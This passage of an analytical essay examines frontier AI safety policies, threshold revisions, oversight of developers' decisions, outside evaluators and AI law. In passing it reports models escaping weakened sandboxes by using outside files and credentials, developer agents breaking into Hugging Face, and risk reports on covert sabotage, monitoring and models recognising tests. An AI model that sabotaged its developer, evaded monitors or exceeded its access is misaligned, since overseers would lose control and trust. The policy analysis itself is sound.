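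If a model is above the threshold, the policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers it. But Anthropic's declaration did not concern any released model, so it may not trigger this requirement by itself.

### What the sabotage risk reports added

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a model at AI R&D-4 to have ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.5 already had, and a written argument about misalignment. Anthropic promised to write this argument, as a sabotage risk report, for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which meant it could comply "without making difficult calls about edge cases". Anthropic was applying precautionary classification to a piece of analysis instead of a filter.

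The reports examine whether a model would sabotage the company's work and whether anyone would notice, which is a more useful question than whether it can replace a junior researcher. For example, in the misalignment chapter of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misbehaviour. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

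One gap in this approach was that Opus 4.5 got no full report, although Anthropic had found AI R&D-4 hard to rule out for that model. Anthropic had already published a report on Opus 4 that it thought would meet the standard. A preliminary audit then found less misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.5 than in Opus 4, and Anthropic was confident that it could make at least as strong a case for the newer model. That may well be true, but the comparison is with an earlier, less capable model.

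The other gap is that sabotage is only one danger of automated research. Progress could become too fast for developers to evaluate new risks, even if every model did exactly what they wanted. The company said it no longer expected its AI R&D-4 tests to be "load-bearing", meaning that its decisions would not depend on them. It also planned to keep improving the tests, which was important because a sabotage report cannot show how fast research is accelerating.

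### The rewrite of February 2026

A developer that writes a threshold years in advance will probably get some of it wrong, and may discover the mistake only when a model comes close to it. By then the threshold is about to cost the developer money, so outsiders have good reason to be suspicious of any change. Anthropic had already changed one threshold in October 2024, when it turned its threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to survive and spread by itself, into a checkpoint that required only more testing and faster preparation. It had decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3.

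Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6 and replaced AI R&D-4 with a much higher threshold. Anthropic would consider the new threshold crossed if a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company no longer had to rule out AI R&D-4, which it had struggled to do. The policy kept the concern about sabotage as a separate threshold, based on how much people rely on a model and what the model has access to. This change was probably an improvement for sabotage risk, since a model can do damage inside a company without being able to replace a researcher.

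Anthropic made a larger change to what happens when a model crosses a threshold. It dropped its promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and said it could not commit to unilaterally following all its recommendations for the industry. In practice, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better.

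Anthropic gave several reasons for scaling back its safety policy. One was that its biology test results were ambiguous. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), an Italian news report, explains that this made it hard to build public agreement around the thresholds as red lines. The company had also found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid. Its main argument was that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

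The company still promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model above the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until the company can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In April, it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances.

Mowshowitz, in his essay on trust and the new policy, objects that people relied on the old promises when they made important decisions. He argues that breaking those promises, even for good reasons, makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly and in advance. He also reports the view of Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes and considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. GovAI takes a position between the two. It prefers honesty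 about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic's reasons do not all support the same change. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to rewrite the tests and perhaps the thresholds, but the old policy already dealt with ambiguity by requiring the stronger safeguards when in doubt. The argument from competition explains why Anthropic dropped its promise to stop. That argument has some force, since a lone pause might achieve little, but it depends on a forecast of what competitors will do, and a company that profits from continuing is badly placed to judge that impartially.

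Anthropic has since revised the AI research threshold twice. In April 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* compared the pace of progress with what the company would expect without AI's help. Version 3.4, in July, also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained pace the company has observed without significant help from AI. If progress would have slowed to half its usual rate but AI tools kept it steady, the company would have met the doubling condition under the April wording but not the July wording. Version 3.4 also requires that the trend seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas previously it was enough that it "could".

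Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-reinforcing progress, which a steady pace would not indicate. This reason is coherent, but both changes made the threshold harder to reach as the company's models were approaching it. The best evidence that Anthropic was not simply avoiding the threshold is that four months later it declared the stricter version met.

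### The novel-weapons threshold in version 3.3

In May 2026, Anthropic redefined its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold, now called CB-2, became easier to meet in one respect and harder in another.

| | Wording from February 2026 | Wording from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Substitutes for scarce human expertise that is the main barrier |
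| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Possible damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Basis for comparison | None given | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The threshold now covers more weapons, because they no longer have to be far worse than COVID-19. But it also requires more of the model, which must enable a team to complete the whole project, from design to release, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

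Anthropic said it changed the definition to track the threat more closely. The new definition is also more specific, so outsiders have a clearer claim to debate. "Significant help" is vague, whereas a shortage of specialists is a plausible explanation of what holds such teams back.

Later test results show how much the wording can matter. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of two exercises with Claude Mythos 5.2, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Each had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the work without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often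 misjudged which ideas were new.

Under the February wording, a critic could argue that saving experts weeks of work is significant help, and then only the scale of the damage would be in dispute. Under the May wording, saved time counts only if the model can substitute for the rare specialist, and the low feasibility scores are good evidence that it cannot.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but wants Anthropic to say what score would have put the model above it. He describes the current process as gathering a lot of data and then going by feel. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but doubts it would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His objection applies to both wordings, since neither is tied to a score. Before testing its next model, a developer could address the objection by publishing the results that would change its mind.

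### Safeguards that cover a different threat

Anthropic designed each part of ASL-3 for particular threats, although the name suggests a general level of protection. The security standard, for example, excludes sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that its main worry in biology was large numbers of people getting unrestricted access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. A few employees capable of stealing the weights therefore made little difference to that risk.

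This reasoning makes sense for CBRN-3. But the policy also required ASL-3 security for AI R&D-4. Anthropic noted in the same explanation that the threat at that threshold was mostly a model sabotaging the company from within, and generally did not depend on theft. A model could therefore have had every ASL-3 security control in place and still posed much of that threat, and the written argument about misalignment had to address that remaining risk.

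Anthropic's tests of unsafe behaviour show the same separation. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Filters that block questions about weapons do not prevent this behaviour, however strict they are.

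Evidence that a safeguard works may cover only one subject. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It had compared its automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The result is reassuring about those classifiers but provides little evidence about protection against cyberattacks.

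Safeguards can also differ between customers of the same model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Fable, which is widely available, has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Anyone describing a model as having strict safeguards from Anthropic therefore gives an incomplete account unless they also explain who can use it without them.

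Matching safeguards to threats is better than protecting against everything equally, which would cost more and obstruct more users. Anthropic openly states the limits of ASL-3. It is a mistake to treat the label as evidence of safety in areas the safeguards were never meant to cover.

### Blocked users and weaker warnings

There is good evidence that broad filters burden legitimate users. The classifiers on Fable block most biology research tasks, as well as high-risk security work such as penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. An older or less capable model answers the blocked requests instead. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If all the blocks were in those two areas, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity.

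Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, the company could have spared users many of the earlier blocks without taking more risk. But Help Net Security doesn't report how many requests the filters still block or how many of those are harmless, so the size of the remaining burden is unclear.

The claim that repeated caution weakens later warnings rests more on argument than on evidence. In the earlier example of a rule-out test, 270 of 1,000 models had high scores. If a developer applied strict safeguards only to those 270, outsiders could infer that a model with those safeguards had a one-in-three chance of being above the threshold. If the developer applied them to all 1,000, the chance would be one in ten, the same as before testing, so outsiders would learn nothing from the classification.

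Anthropic's experience offers some indirect evidence on whether precautionary announcements lead people to stop paying attention. The company had hoped that its thresholds would help build agreement about the risks, but by February 2026 it had concluded that they were too ambiguous for that. It also blamed a political climate in the United States that favoured competitiveness over regulation, so its experience does not show that people had stopped paying attention because of precautionary announcements.

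A developer can avoid much of this problem by announcing its safeguards separately from its findings, as OpenAI did with Astra. Outsiders could see that the later finding was a more serious warning than the first announcement.

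## Finding and correcting a wrong decision

A developer that judges models to be below a risk threshold on limited evidence will sometimes be wrong. The resulting harm depends on how soon someone notices the error and whether the developer still controls the model. Errors are easier to notice if several people saw the evidence when the developer made the decision.

### Who signs off

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision after a comprehensive assessment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust saw the evidence before release, but the policy gave neither a vote. Anthropic also asked internal and outside experts for comments, mainly to improve later assessments. It expected to consult them before a decision only when the stakes were high, so their criticism of an ordinary decision could arrive after the model was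 in use.

A decision to skip the comprehensive assessment got much less review. The policy did not require a written report, a decision by the chief executive, or notice to the board. Anthropic had promised to share summaries of each Capability Report with its staff, but a model that needed only a preliminary assessment had no such report. The outside reviewers who checked the company's procedures each year might have noticed a missing preliminary assessment, but not a wrong judgement about the model.

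The exemption would save little work if every small update had to go to the board. But a short record of the baseline model, the scores and the person who decided would take almost no effort and would give a later reviewer something to check.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group gets a report on every covered model, whether or not a deep dive follows, so the same people review light and thorough assessments. The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a chosen delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them.

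Models outside the framework do not go through this process. The group decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases, but somebody must first notice that a case is unclear. OpenAI generally requires no further safety measures for a model it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below the High threshold, unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly.

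| Decision | Record the policy requires | Who decides | Who else can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2): no comprehensive assessment needed | None | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic (version 2.2): below the thresholds after a comprehensive assessment | Capability Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, trust and staff, with some redactions |
| OpenAI: framework does not apply | None | Safety Advisory Group, in unclear cases | Not specified |
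| OpenAI: below the thresholds, with or without a deep dive | Capabilities Report | Leadership, on the group's advice | Board committee, and staff who ask for a summary |

OpenAI's arrangements may be changing. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company planned in August 2026 to revise the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of use, and that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Those determinations concern whether a model's combined protections are sufficient, so the older rule on capability reports may still apply. But the wording doesn't make clear whether the group still sees every result.

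The group also depends on the people who run the tests and write the reports. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to base decisions to develop or release a model on whether its risks are acceptable, and to define, assign and document responsibility for those risks at every level of the company. A company that skipped a full assessment without recording who made that decision would have trouble showing that it had met the requirement on responsibility.

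### Review under Anthropic's current policy

Since February 2026, Anthropic's Risk Reports have had to cover every public model, so even a lightly tested one eventually appears in a document that outsiders can read. In April, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly.

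The trust now has a say in choosing reviewers, which is an improvement because a company that chooses alone can pick a lenient one. But this new power applies to Risk Reports, which may not cover a lightly tested model for months and may then contain very little about it. A reviewer would need the underlying scores to judge whether the light tests were adequate.

Employees can raise doubts sooner. Under version 2.2, they could report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer could go to the board. In February 2026, Anthropic added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. But an employee who thinks a test underestimated a model may not be alleging a breach, because a company can follow every procedure and still reach the wrong answer. In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised staff a separate way to raise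 concerns about a model's risk level, which fits this situation better.

### How an error comes to light

Even if millions of people use a model after its release, the absence of a disaster is very weak evidence that the developer was right to place it below the threshold. In the earlier cost example, a model above the threshold added 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. If the developer had wrongly placed that model below the threshold, there would still be a 99.9% chance that it caused no attack in its first year.

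Smaller signs are more useful, such as an expert getting unexpectedly good help with a dangerous task, or a user repeatedly trying to get that help. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, lists several ways it may learn of a safety incident, including automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. A developer usually monitors a model less closely after placing it below a threshold, which can make a mistaken decision harder to find. For example, Anthropic's baseline safeguards included automated detection of misuse, but not the specialised classifiers for biological weapons that came with ASL-3.

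Outside testers can look for errors directly, but they need the right access. A tester who has only the public version of a model may see it refuse and learn little about what it can do. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire much deeper access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may get unfinished models, training data, source code and conversations with staff, depending on what each needs.

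Apollo is placing a team of six at OpenAI for four months, under terms that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

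These terms give outsiders a reasonable chance of reporting bad news. But the first assessments cover whether models would work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. None of the four organisations is assigned to check whether OpenAI was right to place a cheap model below the biology threshold.

Better elicitation can also expose an error, or make a correct decision out of date. If a model scores 40% on a test with a 50% cut-off, and new prompting methods and tools raise its score by 2 points a month, it will reach the cut-off in five months without any change to the model itself. The developer will find out only if it retests the model, which is why Anthropic's former six-month trigger applied to existing models too.

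A new model can also give developers reason to recheck their decision about an older one. For example, OpenAI's doubts about GPT-5.3-Codex were a reason to ask whether GPT-5.2-Codex had been below the High threshold for cyberattacks, since the two models' scores were so close. Developers would catch more errors if they did this whenever they couldn't rule out that a close successor had reached the threshold.

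Companies can also find and publish their own mistakes by reviewing past work, but the review may come late. In October 2024, a year after the first version of its policy took effect, Anthropic reported four departures from it, including the weak elicitation and the missing safety buffer. In another case, its teams had replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy with tests they considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

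Incidents usually prompt the largest changes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its work, isolated its training systems from the internet and expanded its monitoring, which it designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The incident exposed weak containment more than a wrong classification, but the new monitoring could help with both problems. An alert about a model doing something it was thought unable to do is a good reason to repeat its capability tests.

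### What a developer can change after release

If a model runs on the developer's own systems, the developer can add filters, limit some abilities to approved customers or, as a last resort, withdraw the model, all without asking its users to do anything.

A company can add filters quickly if it already uses them on other models. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under its baseline safeguards, it was already running ASL-3 filters on other models. If it had later found that Haiku 4.5 was above the biological threshold, it could probably have adapted those filters much faster than it first built them. The mistake would still have mattered, but it might have lasted days instead of months.

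Speed also depends on preparation. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to plan and practise its response to stolen weights, severe jailbreaks and similar emergencies. If several temporary measures were safe enough, the company would choose the one that changed the service least for customers. Staff can act early more easily when they have options between doing nothing and shutting down a product. OpenAI's framework has a fast-track procedure for urgent cases.

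Protections added later cannot undo all of the damage. New filters do not remove instructions that a user has already saved, and better security does not recover stolen weights. The developer should therefore also investigate who used the model while the protections were missing. It can search for past misuse only if it kept records of the relevant conversations.

The developer must also update its account of the risk. Under its governance framework, OpenAI will revise its report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its "most capable frontier models". A small model that it has tested only lightly may not be among these, in which case OpenAI does not have to review it again until there is cause for concern. OpenAI may run light tests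 when it updates a model or suspects that the risk has changed, but the framework sets no fixed schedule for them.

### When the weights are public

None of these corrections works once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can copy them, remove the model's refusals and run it on a private computer, and the developer cannot monitor or withdraw the copies.

Precautionary classification does not help with public weights either. A developer that is unsure about a hosted model can release it behind strict filters, but people who download a model do not have to use the filters. Anthropic noted in version 2.2 that it might be difficult or impossible for a model with public weights to pass the ASL-3 tests of resistance to misuse, because fine-tuning can easily remove its safeguards. If a developer cannot rule out that a model is above the threshold, the only effective precaution is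 to keep its weights private.

OpenAI faced this problem before it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. So it tried to estimate the worst that a skilled, well-funded attacker could do with the larger model.

OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. It then used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous areas. For biology, the model trained on tasks related to creating biological threats and could search the web. For cybersecurity, it practised on hacking challenges in which it could write and run code. OpenAI also asked outside experts to review its methods.

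Even after this training, OpenAI found that the model did not reach the High threshold in either area. It generally did worse than o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. It did slightly better than other models with public weights on some biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that releasing it would not substantially advance what such models could do.

This is much better evidence than a low score from the unmodified model. OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most attackers, so its attempt is a reasonable estimate of what they could have achieved in 2025. But the conclusion also relied on comparisons with o3 and other public models, so it has the weaknesses of any argument by comparison. If OpenAI had underestimated o3, it could have underestimated gpt-oss too.

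Time is a harder problem, because a model with public weights needs a safety margin that lasts for as long as people can use it, while a hosted model needs one that lasts only until its next check. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements after pretraining amount to a factor of three a year, which would compound to a factor of nine over two years. OpenAI's tests could not include methods not yet invented, so they support a firmer conclusion about 2025 than about later years.

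### What the law adds

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can request access to the model through an API (the interface that lets other software use a model) or other technical means, including source code.

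The Commission can also require a provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall can remove a hosted model from the European market but cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must then assess and reduce that risk. The Code of Practice lets a provider do less outside testing of a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one, but the Commission can still ask for the evidence and test the model itself. This makes the Commission one of the few outside bodies that could overturn a developer's decision, though whether it finds a mistake will depend on which models it examines.

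California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies more on publication. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they deploy a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, they must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

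A lightly tested model needs such a report if it meets the computing threshold and is new or substantially modified. But SB 53 does not prescribe the tests, so the report may describe a light assessment if the company's framework calls for one. The framework must also explain how the company decides that a modification is substantial. Many lightly tested models are small and may have used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which would put them outside the definition however capable they are. Outsiders often can't check this because developers rarely publish how many operations a model used.

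The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that honestly misjudged a model on limited evidence would probably not break this rule, but it might if it hid a result that contradicted its conclusion.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows California's law, including the computing threshold and the reports on new and substantially modified models, so it covers lightly tested models to about the same extent. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, which is less time than California allows.

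Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, but an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its framework will accept light testing wherever the framework allows it. To find a wrong decision, the auditor would have to choose some lightly tested models and examine the evidence for each.

States can also go to court. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The allegations he described concern how OpenAI controls its models and how much it values safety, so the court may never examine whether the company correctly placed a particular model below a threshold.

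### Has a developer ever reversed such a decision?

There appears to be no documented case of a developer releasing a model as below a capability threshold and later moving it above. The nearest example is Astra, which OpenAI moved from possibly to definitely above the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. But OpenAI had never placed Astra below that threshold, and it made the change before release.

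Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research does not qualify either, because the company did not withdraw its earlier findings about models it had already released.

The lack of reversals is weak evidence of how often developers are wrong. If they had made 20 decisions of this kind, each with a 5% chance of being mistaken, there would be a 64% chance of at least one mistake. But if somebody discovered and published only one mistake in ten, there would still be a 90% chance of no public reversals.

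Fuller testing would help, but a few good results would still leave a developer's error rate very uncertain. If a developer fully assessed five lightly tested models, chosen at random, and found all five below the threshold, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its error rate would be about 45%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 such models, all correctly classified. No developer has released that many frontier models, so checks of past decisions are more useful for finding particular mistakes than for measuring how common they are.

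Developers also replace their models often enough that a wrong decision about one may stop mattering before anyone discovers it. Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 5.5 strong safeguards against help with known weapons, which Haiku 4.5 lacked at release. The stricter safeguards apply to customers as they move to the newer model, whether or not Anthropic was right about the older one.
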